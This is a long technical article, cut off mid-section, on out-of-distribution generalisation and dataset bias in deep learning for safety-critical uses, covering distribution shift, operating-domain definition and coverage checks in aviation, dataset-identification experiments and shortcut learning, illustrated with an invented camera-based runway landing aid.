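# Out-of-distribution generalisation and dataset bias in deep learning for safety-critical use

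## What it means for a model to fail outside its training conditions

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the ability of a machine-learning model to give correct outputs on inputs unlike its training data. It matters most for deep neural networks, which are layered mathematical functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. These networks learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. A dataset is biased if it differs systematically from the conditions it is meant to represent, for example if it contains mostly daytime photographs but the device also works at night. A network trained on biased data can score well on every test its developers run with similar data and then fail in use. The same can happen if the dataset was a fair sample when it was collected but conditions later change.

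### When a failure can injure people

The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines safety-critical systems as engineered systems whose failure or malfunction can physically harm people, property or the environment. By this definition, the same image classifier is safety-critical when it steers a car but not when it sorts holiday photographs.

The EU AI Act draws a similar line in *Article 3*, which counts a part of a product as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure endangers them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act, states in its recitals that a system intended solely for convenience or user assistance has no safety function. Such a system can still meet the definition if its failure puts people in danger.

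The small calculations from here on use an invented product, a camera aid for landing, and all its numbers are made up. A camera in the aircraft's nose photographs the view ahead during the approach, and a deep network outlines the runway in each image or reports that there is none. A cockpit display uses the outline to show the pilot whether the aircraft is lined up. A wrong outline could lead a pilot towards a taxiway, so the use is safety-critical, even though the maker might describe it as assistance.

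The National Academies define risk by how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and consider a system safe when its risk is below a level that society tolerates. For commercial jets in 2022, the fatality risk was 0.11 per million flights. The committee also compared the 97.0% accuracy of a leading vision algorithm on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with a common requirement that safety-critical systems have an error rate of 10⁻⁹. It concluded that existing machine-learning methods alone cannot close the gap. The comparison is loose because a benchmark counts errors per image and a safety target usually counts failures per hour of operation, but the difference in units does not explain a gap of more than seven orders of magnitude. In an aircraft that uses a neural network, the other systems and the pilot have to compensate for most of the network's errors, and designers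 can plan for that only if they know how often the errors occur and in what conditions.

### How a network learns from examples

The developers of the runway aid start with pairs (x, y), where x is an image and y is its label, here the correct outline as a human annotator drew it. They choose a loss function, a formula that turns the difference between the network's output f(x) and the label y into a number, larger for worse mistakes. Training then means adjusting the parameters, in many small steps, so as to lower the average loss over all N training pairs:

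average loss = (1/N) × [loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f(x_N), y_N)]

Training a model to minimise its average loss on the training set is usually called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the term used in lecture notes from Duke University. Statisticians call average loss "risk". The formula includes only images in the training set. The National Academies point out that the algorithm rarely reaches zero loss, and that even zero loss on the training data would guarantee nothing about new images. For example, a lookup table that stores every training image with its label has zero training loss but is useless on new images.

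The lookup table is an extreme case of overfitting, which the textbook chapter *Generalization* defines as fitting the training data more closely than the underlying distribution. A network that overfits has learned peculiarities of its training sample, such as a smear on the lens during one week of filming, and its error on new images from the same source is higher than necessary.

Developers guard against this by dividing their data into parts, which the EU AI Act defines in law. Training data are used to fit the learnable parameters. Validation data are used to tune everything else, such as the size of the network and the length of training. Testing data provide an independent evaluation before the product goes on the market. *Testing for Overfitting* (2023) describes a typical use of validation data, which is to track the model's error on them during training and stop when it begins to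 rise. It notes that the justification for this practice is usually heuristic. Because developers use validation scores to make choices, those scores overstate the model's performance. A careful team therefore keeps a held-out test set of labelled data that play no part in training or in choosing between models. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) describes the whole field as relying on this simple trick of splitting data, but also reports the complaint that benchmark results transfer poorly to the real world.

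### What a test score assumes

The trick depends on the assumption that examples are "independent and identically distributed" (i.i.d.). This means that every example, in training, testing and operation, is a separate random draw from the same probability distribution P(x, y), which gives the probability of each combination of image and label. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, call this the closed-world assumption and observe that system developers often make it.

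The assumption that data are independent and identically distributed can fail on both counts for the runway aid. Consecutive images from one approach are nearly identical, so they are not independent. The training distribution, the population from which the training data in effect came, is whatever conditions the camera aircraft happened to fly through, perhaps mostly fine days near the maker's home airfield. No one may have chosen those conditions. The National Academies remark that many projects reuse data collected for another purpose, which makes the limits of the data hard to state.

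Once the training distribution and the distribution met in use can differ, the error rate in operation splits into parts:

error in use = training error + generalisation gap + shift gap

Training error is the share of training examples that the network gets wrong. The generalisation gap is the difference between that figure and the error on new data from the training distribution. Overfitting widens this gap, and learning theory can sometimes prove an upper limit on it, called a generalisation bound. The shift gap is the error on the distribution met in use minus the error on new data from the training distribution. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, writes this last step as R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + Δ, where R is average loss, P is the training distribution, Q is the distribution in use and Δ is the change in average loss from P to Q. The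 error in use equals the training error plus the two gaps by definition, so the split needs no assumptions. The shift gap can be negative if conditions in use are easier than those in the training data.

### A day and night example

Suppose the runway detector errs on 1% of day images and 10% of night images, and that 95% of the images in its training distribution show daytime. Its error on that distribution is

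0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.45%.

An airline then fits the aid to a fleet that makes half its landings after dark:

0.50 × 1% + 0.50 × 10% = 5.5%.

The network is unchanged and performs exactly as well on each kind of image as before. If its training error was 0.4%, its operational error is 0.4 + 1.05 + 4.05 = 5.5%. Most of that error, 4.05 percentage points, is the shift gap. The error on a held-out test set with the original mix would have been 1.45%, which is correct for that mix but does not include the shift gap.

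The weakness at night also follows from the training objective, which minimises average error, because night images have a weight of only 5% in that average. Halving the night error, from 10% to 5%, would lower the overall error by 0.25 points. Reducing the day error from 1% to 0.7% would lower it by 0.285 points, so minimising the average favours the daytime improvement. The National Academies list this among the causes of distribution shift problems: statistical learning trades performance on rare cases for performance on common ones, and error rises when the rare cases become common. Their example is a medical imaging system trained on a university hospital's patients and then used in a hospital with a very different mix of patients, such as military veterans or people from rural areas.

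The example is mild in that the data contain some night images, so anyone who scores day and night separately will find the 10%. With no night images, the training data put no limit on the night error. Zhao gives a short proof, which can be applied to the yes-or-no question of whether an image contains a runway. Suppose two possible worlds have the same answer for every daytime image and opposite answers for every night image. The training data are identical in both worlds, so the resulting network is too. Its night error rates in the two worlds add up to 100%, so in at least one of them it is wrong on at least half the night images. Real night images are not this contrived, and networks do often carry over something they learned from daytime images. But the reason to expect this is knowledge of runways and cameras, which the engineer has to bring from outside the dataset.

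### Covariate, label and concept shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution and the distribution encountered in use. Statisticians classify shifts by factoring P(x, y) as either P(x)P(y | x) or P(y)P(x | y), where the bar means "given", and identifying which factor has changed.

**Covariate shift** changes P(x), the mix of inputs, but not P(y | x), the right answer for a given input. Hodge and colleagues give the same example used above, the move from day to night. They also trace covariate shift to hardware, such as a blurred camera or a worn mounting that has begun to vibrate.

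**Label shift** changes P(y), how common each class is, but not P(x | y), how each class looks. Suppose half the patients in a hospital's training data have a lung disease, and a certain shadow appears on 90% of X-rays from ill patients and 10% of those from healthy ones. A patient with the shadow then has a 90% chance of having the disease. At a screening clinic, only 10% of patients are ill. Of 1,000 patients, 90 of the 100 ill ones and 90 of the 900 healthy ones have the shadow, so a patient with the shadow now has a 50% chance of having the disease. *Shift Happens* (2021) describes the standard correction, which uses Bayes' theorem to recompute the predictions once the new class frequencies are known. Hodge and colleagues also count the appearance of a class that was absent from training as label shift, but this correction cannot handle that case.

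**Concept shift** changes P(y | x) itself. For example, if an airport starts using a former taxiway as a runway before repainting it, the same picture now has a different correct label. *Shift Happens* describes concept shift as generally hard to adapt to, because the relationship between input and label has changed in an unknown way.

*Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), on estimating how common each class is in new data, reports that under its assumptions data alone cannot separate label shift from covariate shift. Before any diagnoses come back, the clinic can observe only that shadows appear on 18% of X-rays, compared with 50% at the hospital. Label shift would explain this with 10% of patients ill. Covariate shift would explain it equally well, with the hospital's probabilities of disease unchanged at 90% with a shadow and 10% without, and about 24% of patients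 ill. Telling the two apart requires new labels or knowledge of why the patients differ. According to Zhao, the most common mistake in this area is naming a shift without checking whether it is plausible that the supposedly stable part stayed the same.

### Three situations that share the name "out-of-distribution"

The operational design domain (ODD) of a system is the written list of conditions in which it may operate. For the runway aid, the list might specify paved runways, day or night, and visibility above 5 km. The conditions in the ODD can differ from those in the training images, and both can differ from what the network has learned. Hodge and colleagues map the regions where these three do not coincide, using a traffic-sign detector as their example, and call all of them "out-of-distribution".

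| Where the input lies | Traffic-sign detector (Hodge and colleagues) | Runway aid (invented) | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the ODD | A Chinese sign, for a car developed for the European market | A grass airstrip | Decline to operate, or widen the ODD and redo the work |
| Inside the ODD, poorly covered by data | A rare sign found in only a few training images | Wet runways at night, a dozen images in 100,000 | Collect more data |
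| Inside the ODD, covered by data, badly learned | A sign the model missed because of how developers set up its training | Runways in low sun, thousands of images, outlines still wrong | Change the model or its training |

The term "out-of-distribution" is more useful in its strict sense, "unlike the training distribution", but only the poorly covered wet runways are sure to qualify. The low-sun images look just like training data, so a component that flags unfamiliar inputs will not flag them. The grass airstrip is usually unfamiliar but need not be, since the camera aircraft may have filmed a few hundred grass strips that the ODD later excluded. The distinction between thin coverage and bad learning is also less sharp than it appears in the table. As the National Academies note, an image has so many pixels that every image lies far from every other. There is also no settled measure of when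 a region counts as covered.

Low accuracy in use can also come from shortcuts, which can occur in more than one of the table's categories. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably in use. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that used background snow as evidence of a bear. Such a system can do well on held-out images from the same collection, because the bears in those images also appear with snow.

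### The order of the work

A team showing that the runway aid is fit for use, or a regulator judging that claim, has to address these matters roughly in sequence. The team writes the ODD and checks whether the images cover it, then searches the data for bias and the network for shortcuts. It estimates the error on a held-out test set and considers what learning theory can add to that estimate. Next it measures and predicts the shift gap, chooses training methods that might shrink it, and tests and verifies the finished network before release. In flight, an OOD detector can flag images unlike the training data, while staff on the ground monitor the fleet's performance from month to month. Every one of these steps is harder for general-purpose language models, because their makers seldom confine them to conditions as narrow as a runway approach. Finally, the team assembles its evidence into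 a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use, and submits it to reviewers who look for flaws.

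## Defining the operating conditions and checking that the data cover them

A team can check its images against an ODD only if each condition is a parameter with a range of permitted values. "Good visibility" is too vague, but anyone with the weather reports can check which images meet "visibility above 5 km". Other parameters for the runway aid might be the distance to the runway, its width and surface, the height of the sun and the brightness of the runway lights.

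### One list for the system and one for the network

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, asks for two lists of operating conditions in its 2024 guidance on machine learning, which is not yet binding. The first, the operational domain (OD), gives the conditions in which the whole system has to work. The second, the operational design domain (ODD), applies to the learned component, meaning the model plus the ordinary software and hardware that prepare its inputs and process its outputs. The ODD refines the OD and adds parameters that matter only to the model, such as image contrast or blur from a vibrating camera. Car makers, by contrast, usually use "ODD" for the system-level list.

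For the runway aid, part of the two lists might look like this (all numbers are invented):

| Condition | OD of the aid | ODD of the network | What the data need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance and runway width | 1 to 6 km away, 30 to 60 m wide | Runway 14 to 172 pixels wide in the image | Images across the whole range of pixel widths |
| Visibility | Above 5 km | Above 4 km | A weather report stored with each image |
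| Surface | Paved, wet or dry | The same | A "wet" or "dry" tag from an annotator |
| Vibration | Not listed | Blur of up to 3 pixels | Images from the production camera and mounting |

The first row describes a condition by how it appears in the camera image. If the camera has 50 pixels per degree, the runway's width in pixels is about 2,865 × width / distance, so a 30-metre runway at 2 km and a 60-metre runway at 4 km both appear 43 pixels wide. In the second row, the network's range is wider than the system's, which EASA allows in exceptional cases if the extra data improve the model. More often the network's range is narrower, because the model performs well enough in only part of the OD. The range of one parameter can also depend on another. For example, the team might require 8 km of visibility at night.

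The last column shows how data requirements follow from the ODD. EASA wants developers to write these requirements down, including the accuracy of the labels, the origin of the data, and the completeness and representativeness of each dataset. The team also has to tag each image with conditions that the network does not receive as inputs, such as the weather. Without these tags, nobody can later count the images of wet runways at night. Where images are missing, EASA accepts synthetic images and altered copies of existing ones as a supplement, although a mirrored image gives the network another training example without adding another airport. EASA would like the test set to consist mainly of real data.

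### A real example from collision avoidance

*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) gives both lists for a prototype at the German Aerospace Center (DLR). The prototype warns pilots of an imminent mid-air collision and advises them to climb, descend or turn. Its neural networks compress a table of precomputed advice that is too large for current certified aircraft computers.

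The OD of the whole system covers altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet and climb and descent rates of up to 5,000 feet per minute, and it excludes adverse weather. One of the networks gives only vertical advice, which depends on the difference in height between the two aircraft, so its ODD uses relative altitude instead of absolute altitude. The range is −10,000 to 10,000 feet because two aircraft, one climbing and the other descending at 5,000 feet per minute, can close a gap of 10,000 feet in the 60 seconds that the ODD allows before they come too close. The ODD also keeps the flight rules (visual or instrument), since these affect how pilots fly and therefore which encounters appear in the data.

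The level of detail in an ODD affects which data count as inside it. Werner and colleagues compare the ODD for the horizontal network, which has 16 attributes, with an earlier six-attribute ODD for a similar system. The earlier ODD did not mention the type of aircraft, so data from helicopters would have counted as inside it.

Other entries show how an ODD can be precise and still unrealistic. The DLR team set the pilot's reaction time to 0 seconds and the GPS error to none. It also left the "distribution" column blank for every parameter that varies, to be filled in after data collection. If the team later uses that column to judge whether the data are representative, the check will be circular, because a dataset always matches a distribution copied from itself. The table format also cannot express a range that depends on another parameter. It would have to list the runway aid's visibility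 as "above 5 km", which would wrongly admit a night landing at 6 km.

### Counting combinations

Checking each parameter separately is not enough, because a dataset can have many images of wet runways and many of night landings but hardly any of wet runways at night. If the team describes the conditions with ten parameters, with five possible values each, there are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations, and 100,000 images can cover at most about 1% of them.

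Software testers often settle for covering every pair of parameter values. Ten parameters with five values each form 45 pairs of parameters and 45 × 25 = 1,125 pairs of values. Each image has a value for every parameter, so it covers 45 pairs of values, and a few dozen well-chosen images can cover them all. EASA expects developers to evaluate the trained model "with a coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters". It also expects the test data to cover the whole ODD with the "necessary" completeness, but does not say how much is necessary.

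Pairwise coverage can miss a failure that needs three conditions at once. The four images below cover every pair of values for three two-valued parameters:

| Image | Surface | Time | Runway lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wet | Day | Bright |
| 2 | Dry | Night | Bright |
| 3 | Wet | Night | Dim |
| 4 | Dry | Day | Dim |

No image shows bright lights on a wet runway at night, when reflections might hide the runway's edge. Ten parameters with five values each give 120 × 125 = 15,000 combinations of three values, and 40 images cover fewer than a third of them. Pairwise coverage also requires only one image per pair, and one correct outline is very weak evidence of how often the network is wrong in those conditions.

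Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, set a stricter standard by requiring the data to cover every combination of parameters that matters. Their method first merges related parameters where possible, for example the type and intensity of rain. It then finds dependencies between parameters and uses them to remove combinations that are impossible or harmless. Finally, it divides each parameter into bins, more finely where safety depends on it, and lists the combinations of bins that contain no data.

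They tried this on the vertical collision-avoidance network, whose five input variables had 100, 32, 32, 60 and 9 bins, giving 55,296,000 combinations. Two simplifications reduced this to 192,000. The other aircraft always flew level in the simulations, so its climb rate needed only one bin, and the team ignored the system's previous advice.

Physics then removed more. Two aircraft can collide only if they can close the gap in height in the time τ that remains before they are closest. The team therefore kept only height differences up to

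h_max(τ) = min(1,500 ft, 100 ft + 3,200 ft/min × τ),

where 100 feet is the height difference that counts as a near collision and 3,200 feet per minute is the fastest climb or descent. With 10 seconds left, the limit is about 633 feet. The team also dropped encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically, which left 76,416 combinations.

Existing simulations had produced 1.97 million rows of data, which covered 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations (3.36%) and 2,001 of the 76,416 that remained (2.62%). Nobody had designed the simulations for coverage, so the low figures are unsurprising, but they show that a dataset with many rows can still miss most combinations. Engineers can use the resulting list of missing combinations to create new simulations.

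The reductions need closer scrutiny than the percentages. The largest, by a factor of 288, depends on how the team set up its simulations, but in real traffic the other aircraft may climb. It also depends on the team's choice to ignore the previous advice, which is one of the network's inputs. Dropping encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart is also less safe than it looks, because a faulty network could output advice to turn back towards the other aircraft.

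Stefani and colleagues state that a covered bin shows only that someone tried those conditions, not that the network behaved correctly. Their demonstration had too few parameters to need the merging step. It was also an easy case because the ODD parameters are the same numbers that the network receives as input. The runway aid receives an image instead, and millions of different images can share the same distance, visibility and surface.

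### Checking the proportions

A dataset that covers every combination of conditions is complete, but it may still contain far too many images of summer afternoons. To be representative, it must also contain the conditions in the proportions met in use. These two aims conflict when a condition is rare. If it occurs in one landing in 10,000, a representative set of 100,000 images contains only ten examples. The team can collect more examples of the rare condition and then weight the results by how often each condition occurs in use, as in the earlier day and night calculation.

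For simple parameters such as altitude or time of day, EASA suggests goodness-of-fit tests, which ask whether a dataset could plausibly be a random sample from a stated distribution. The chi-squared test compares the observed count O in each bin with the expected count E:

χ² = sum over bins of (O − E)² / E

Suppose half of all landings take place at night, and 520 of 1,000 images show night. Then χ² = 20²/500 + 20²/500 = 1.6, which is below 3.84, the usual limit for two bins, so the dataset passes. With 100,000 images and the same 52% share, χ² = 160 and the dataset fails. Yet a set of 20 images with 12 at night, or 60%, passes. The team needs to know whether the difference is large enough to matter, but the test only measures how strong the evidence is that a difference exists.

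The DLR group ran into this problem with the same 1.97 million rows. In *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) found that the chi-squared test rejected even a parameter that matched its target almost perfectly, so they replaced it with two measures of the size of the difference. The first is Cramér's V, here √(χ²/n), where n is the number of samples. It equals 0.04 for both of the larger runway datasets, a value the group's scale rates as excellent. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum over bins of P × ln(P/Q), where P is the share a bin should have and Q is its share in the dataset.

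The relative altitude data filled about 90% of the bins, but most values lay within 500 feet of zero, while the target distribution was much broader. The KL divergence was 1.04, a clear fail on the group's scale, but Cramér's V was 0.17, which counts as good.

Part of the disagreement comes from empty bins, where Q = 0 makes the KL divergence infinite. Stefani and colleagues avoided this by giving each empty bin a share of one in a million, but the result depends on the share chosen. If one bin that should hold 1% of the data is empty and the rest are in proportion, the divergence is 0.08 ("good") with a share of one in a million and 0.15 ("moderate") with one in a billion. The group therefore applies the two measures only once every bin contains data. It describes its thresholds as guidance, not regulatory limits.

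The target distributions came from expert judgement, and the group acknowledges that real encounters cluster at small height differences. The poor score for altitude may therefore be due as much to the target as to the data. An airline's flight records would be a better source of target distributions for the runway aid.

Checking each parameter separately cannot detect missing combinations. Suppose half of all landings are at night and 30% are on wet runways. A dataset with 50% night landings on dry runways, 30% day landings on wet runways and 20% day landings on dry runways matches both figures but contains no night landings on wet runways.

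### Checks for images

EASA accepts that simple parameters "might be too shallow" for images, because no one can list every possible background. It names several methods that work on the data more directly.

One way to check coverage is to compress each image into two or three numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most, and plot the results. Gaps in the plot may point to missing conditions, and dense clusters to repeated ones. But a gap can also appear where no real image could lie, and two or three numbers leave out most of what is in a photograph.

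Entropy measures how varied or unpredictable data are. The team probably needs more images in regions of high entropy, such as approaches over a crowded city, than over the sea. Similarity measures compare individual samples from two datasets, such as the training and test sets. A close match is only partly reassuring, because both sets may come from the same camera aircraft and share the same gaps.

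EASA also describes a discriminator, a function that takes a dataset and returns the probability that it comes from the intended distribution. The runway team could build something similar by training a classifier to tell its own images from a sample taken on airline flights. The images would need labels for their source but no outlines. If the classifier succeeds, the two collections differ, though perhaps only in a harmless detail such as the camera's colour balance. Failure doesn't show that the collections are the same, because a better classifier might still tell them apart. Researchers have run this kind of experiment on well-known image collections, and the results are relevant to dataset bias.

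To find out how well such methods work in practice, EASA commissioned a two-year project called MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval). Airbus Protect, a safety consultancy within Airbus, carried it out with LNE, France's national testing laboratory, and Numalis, a company that makes tools for verifying AI. The final report, *MLEAP* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, May 2024), draws on more than 80 references and identifies more than fifteen factors that influence whether data are complete and representative. The project team tried the most promising methods on small practice datasets, then on larger ones, and finally on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, spotting damage on aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft. The project also studied bounds on the generalisation gap, a topic in learning theory.

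None of the methods Galibert and colleagues tested could isolate even a subset of those factors. Most of the tools were designed for other purposes and gave little direct, measurable information about completeness or representativeness. The results were "fuzzy" and needed careful analysis by experts, and the tests on numerical representations of speech produced nothing useful. They still dismissed few of the methods, because using several together can help to organise an expert's assessment. The runway team therefore cannot certify its dataset with a single score. A reviewer should ask which methods the team used, what each could have detected, and who interpreted the results.

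### Does the network see the same conditions?

All of these checks start from a list of conditions that people thought of. Ryan and McDermid, in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, a position paper from a 2024 safety conference, argue that relying too heavily on such a list creates false confidence. When people design and operate a machine, the designers and operators understand its operating conditions in broadly the same way and can notice when the machine leaves them. A neural network receives arrays of numbers, and the conditions in which it works well may not match human categories like "fog" or "night". Fog that is hard for a driver may be easy for a network. A painting on a wall, which would not fool a driver, caused one widely used object detector to report a bus.

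On this view, adding more conditions to the ODD and more data to the training set closes a few gaps but doesn't remove the mismatch, perhaps at a cost out of proportion to the benefit. Ryan and McDermid would still use a human-made ODD to design the network. They would then probe the trained network to find the conditions in which it actually works, and protect the system against the gaps. They would retrain only if a gap was dangerous and nothing else could deal with it, because retraining may move the gaps and force the team to repeat the safety analysis. They are unsure how feasible the probing is.

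The network's ODD need not be defined only in human terms. EASA's version includes sensor properties such as blur and contrast, and Werner and colleagues express each condition in terms of the network's input. This works well for collision avoidance, where the network receives a few physical quantities, but less well for the runway aid, because pixel width and contrast describe the image without showing which features the network relies on. Stefani and colleagues also acknowledge that, with their own method, inputs spread evenly over the ODD may not be spread evenly over the network's internal representation.

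A human-made list is also necessary for reasons unrelated to how the network works. Before an approach, a pilot has to know whether the aid is approved for it, and can check the visibility but not the state of the network's internal layers. The team also has to send its camera aircraft to places and in weather that people can name. The ODD is therefore still needed to limit use and plan data collection, but the objection is a reason not to treat coverage of the ODD as evidence that the network performs well.

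For that evidence, the team also has to examine the trained network, and on this point the two sides disagree less than they first appear to. Galibert and colleagues judge data using both the ODD, which guides collection beforehand, and the trained model, whose behaviour shows what the data still lack. If the runway network's errors cluster where a river runs beside the runway, the team can add "parallel river", which nobody had thought to list, to the ODD and film more runways with that feature.

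## Finding dataset bias and the shortcuts a model has learned

The runway team can add "parallel river" to its ODD only after someone notices the river. Comparing the team's images with other collections, or experimenting on the trained network, can reveal biases that nobody thought to list.

### How bias gets into the data

Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, name four kinds of bias in image collections, including selection, capture and label bias. Selection bias comes from the choice of scenes, for example when the camera aircraft flies mostly on fine days. Capture bias comes from how people take the pictures. In one dataset in the study, most cars appear from the side. A test camera with a better lens than the production model has a similar effect, because it gives the network sharper images than it will receive in service. Label bias arises when annotators follow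 different rules, for example on whether to include the paved shoulders in a runway's outline.

Negative-set bias is bias in the examples that do not show the object. If all the "no runway" images come from cruising flight, the network never has to tell a runway from a motorway. To measure this effect, Torralba and Efros trained car and person detectors on six datasets, then tested each against background images pooled from all six. For three of the datasets, performance fell by about 20%.

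Image processing is another source of dataset bias. Software usually shrinks each photograph to a fixed size, often 224 × 224 pixels, before the network receives it. Each new pixel blends several old ones, so the small image carries faint traces of the original size. Compression also leaves traces. A network can learn all these traces, even though people rarely notice them.

### Name That Dataset

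If two collections were fair samples of the same visual world, nobody could tell which one a picture came from. Torralba and Efros tested this idea with "Name That Dataset". They trained a simple classifier to identify the source of an image, using 1,000 images from each of 12 popular datasets. On new images it was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. Some of the datasets had different aims, such as street scenes or single objects, so the researchers repeated the test with only cropped pictures of cars from five datasets. The classifier was still right 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

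They also measured how well classifiers trained on one dataset worked on the others. Car classifiers had an average precision (a score for ranking pictures with cars above pictures without) of 53.4% on their own dataset and 27.5% on the others. This drop reflects difficulty as well as bias, because some datasets are easier than others. A person classifier trained on ImageNet did better on the other datasets than on its own, mainly because two of them contain very easy pictures.

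Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the test with YFCC, CC and DataComp, three much larger collections of web images whose makers had tried to include varied images. A modern network trained on a million images from each collection correctly identified the source of 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty researchers with a background in machine learning averaged 45.4%, although they could browse labelled examples without a time limit.

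The network had not simply memorised its training images. When Liu and He drew three "datasets" at random from YFCC alone, accuracy on new images was about 33%, which is chance level. They also trained and tested networks on images with added noise, blur or altered colours, and accuracy stayed between 75% and 81%. Even at 32 × 32 pixels it was 68.4%. They concluded that the network uses more than low-level traces such as those left by compression. But a tiny network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%, which suggests that the task may not require understanding what the pictures show.

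### The challenge from image size

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) argue in *What Are We Really Measuring?* that the networks mostly detect the original size of the image. The three collections have different typical resolutions, and resizing every picture to 224 × 224 does not remove the traces of its original size. They tested this idea in several ways.

They first generated textures with no recognisable content and gave them to three networks already trained to identify which dataset an image came from. Of 1,000 textures made at 100 × 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp, each network assigned between 746 and 831 to DataComp. At 640 × 640, a size common in CC, each assigned between 493 and 571 to CC. The networks respond to resolution when images have no recognisable content, but this does not show how much they rely on it in real photographs.

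Next, Saleknia and Sabokrou shrank every image to 112 × 112 pixels and enlarged it again to 224 × 224, to blur the differences between traces left by earlier resizing. Accuracy fell from about 85% to about 70%. Some of the drop may come from lost content, since the smaller images have only a quarter as many pixels. The networks were still right more than twice as often as they would be by chance.

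In another experiment, they trained networks only on the detail that resizing removes, and accuracy rose to 88–89%. They take this as evidence that resizing artefacts are enough to identify a dataset. However, this detail includes the edges of objects, so the images also contain some content.

Finally, they tried to measure differences in content alone. They used DINOv2, a network trained without labels to give similar numerical descriptions to altered copies of the same picture. An algorithm then sorted the descriptions into three groups without knowing which dataset each picture came from. Under the most favourable matching of groups to datasets, 47% of the images were in the right group, compared with 33% by chance. The same method put 82% of the images in the right group on a standard collection of pictures of ten kinds of object, so it can find clear differences in content where they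 exist.

Saleknia and Sabokrou conclude that the web datasets differ much less in content than one would infer from the 84.7%. They are probably right, but 47% is likely an underestimate, because sorting pictures into groups picks up the largest differences, such as people versus landscapes, and can miss smaller ones that still separate the datasets. A simple classifier trained on the same DINOv2 descriptions, but with the dataset labels, scored 66.9%.

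Another of their checks suggests that some of that 66.9% comes from resolution. They used software to sharpen DataComp images without changing what the images show. A simple classifier could tell originals from sharpened copies 76.6% of the time, while sorting into groups did no better than chance. They count this in favour of sorting, because the difference has nothing to do with content. But the difference was present in the descriptions, so sorting could miss a difference in content in the same way.

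*Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (Zeng, Yin and Liu, 2024) provides better evidence on content because it uses captions, which contain almost no information about resizing. A language model wrote a one-sentence caption for each image, and a classifier trained on the captions alone identified the right dataset 63.8% of the time. With longer descriptions, accuracy rose to 66.1%.

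| What the classifier received (YFCC, CC and DataComp) | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Fine detail removed by resizing | 88–89% | Saleknia and Sabokrou |
| Full images | 84.7% | Liu and He |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% | Zeng and colleagues |
| Images shrunk to 112 × 112 and enlarged again | 68–72% | Saleknia and Sabokrou |
| Images at 32 × 32 pixels | 68.4% | Liu and He |
| One-sentence captions | 63.8% | Zeng and colleagues |
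| Average colour of each image | 48.5% | Zeng and colleagues |
| DINOv2 descriptions, sorted without dataset labels | 47.0% | Saleknia and Sabokrou |
| Guessing | 33.3% | |

The training sets differed in size, so small gaps between the rows mean little. The datasets seem to differ considerably in content, and traces of resizing make them even easier to tell apart.

Name That Dataset therefore shows whether two collections differ, but not whether the difference matters. The same limit applies when the runway team compares its own images with a sample from airline flights, so the team should first give both sets the same resolution and compression. It can then look at the images the classifier classifies most confidently, as Torralba and Efros did, and check whether their distinguishing features are related to runways.

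### When a difference becomes a shortcut

A difference between sources becomes dangerous when it also predicts the label. Suppose the runway team filmed its "runway" images during descent and its "no runway" images in cruise. The horizon would sit at a different height in the two groups, and a network could learn to report a runway whenever the horizon is at its descent height. It would do well on held-out images from the same flights, but it might report a runway when an aircraft descends towards a motorway.

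Geirhos and colleagues popularised the term "shortcut learning" for this in a 2020 review. ERM encourages it because the average loss depends only on whether the output is right, so the model can use any feature that predicts the label. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) adds the condition that a shortcut is not causally related to the task. That condition fits some cases badly, such as chest drains, which are tubes that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A patient has a drain because of the disease, but the drain is a poor basis for diagnosis because the patients who most need a diagnosis have not had a drain yet.

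A related problem is underspecification, which D'Amour and colleagues examined in a 2020 paper. Training is underspecified if it can produce many networks that score equally well on held-out data from the training distribution but behave differently under distribution shift. In their experiments, networks that differed only in their random seed had similar test scores, but their accuracy varied on unfamiliar data, such as retina photographs from a type of camera absent from the training set.

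For the runway aid, suppose network A relies on painted markings and is wrong on 1% of test images, where the paint has worn away. Network B relies on the horizon and is also wrong on 1%, where the camera aircraft was climbing near a runway. Both score 99%, so the test gives the team no reason to prefer either. On 1,000 images of descents towards motorways, network A might report a handful of runways and network B nearly 1,000. The team needs images like these, in which the two cues point to different answers, because a larger test set from the same flights would not help it choose between the networks.

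### Pneumonia across three hospital systems

The standard example of a shortcut in medicine comes from Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays at Mount Sinai but 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. They trained neural networks on data from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and tested them on new patients from all three.

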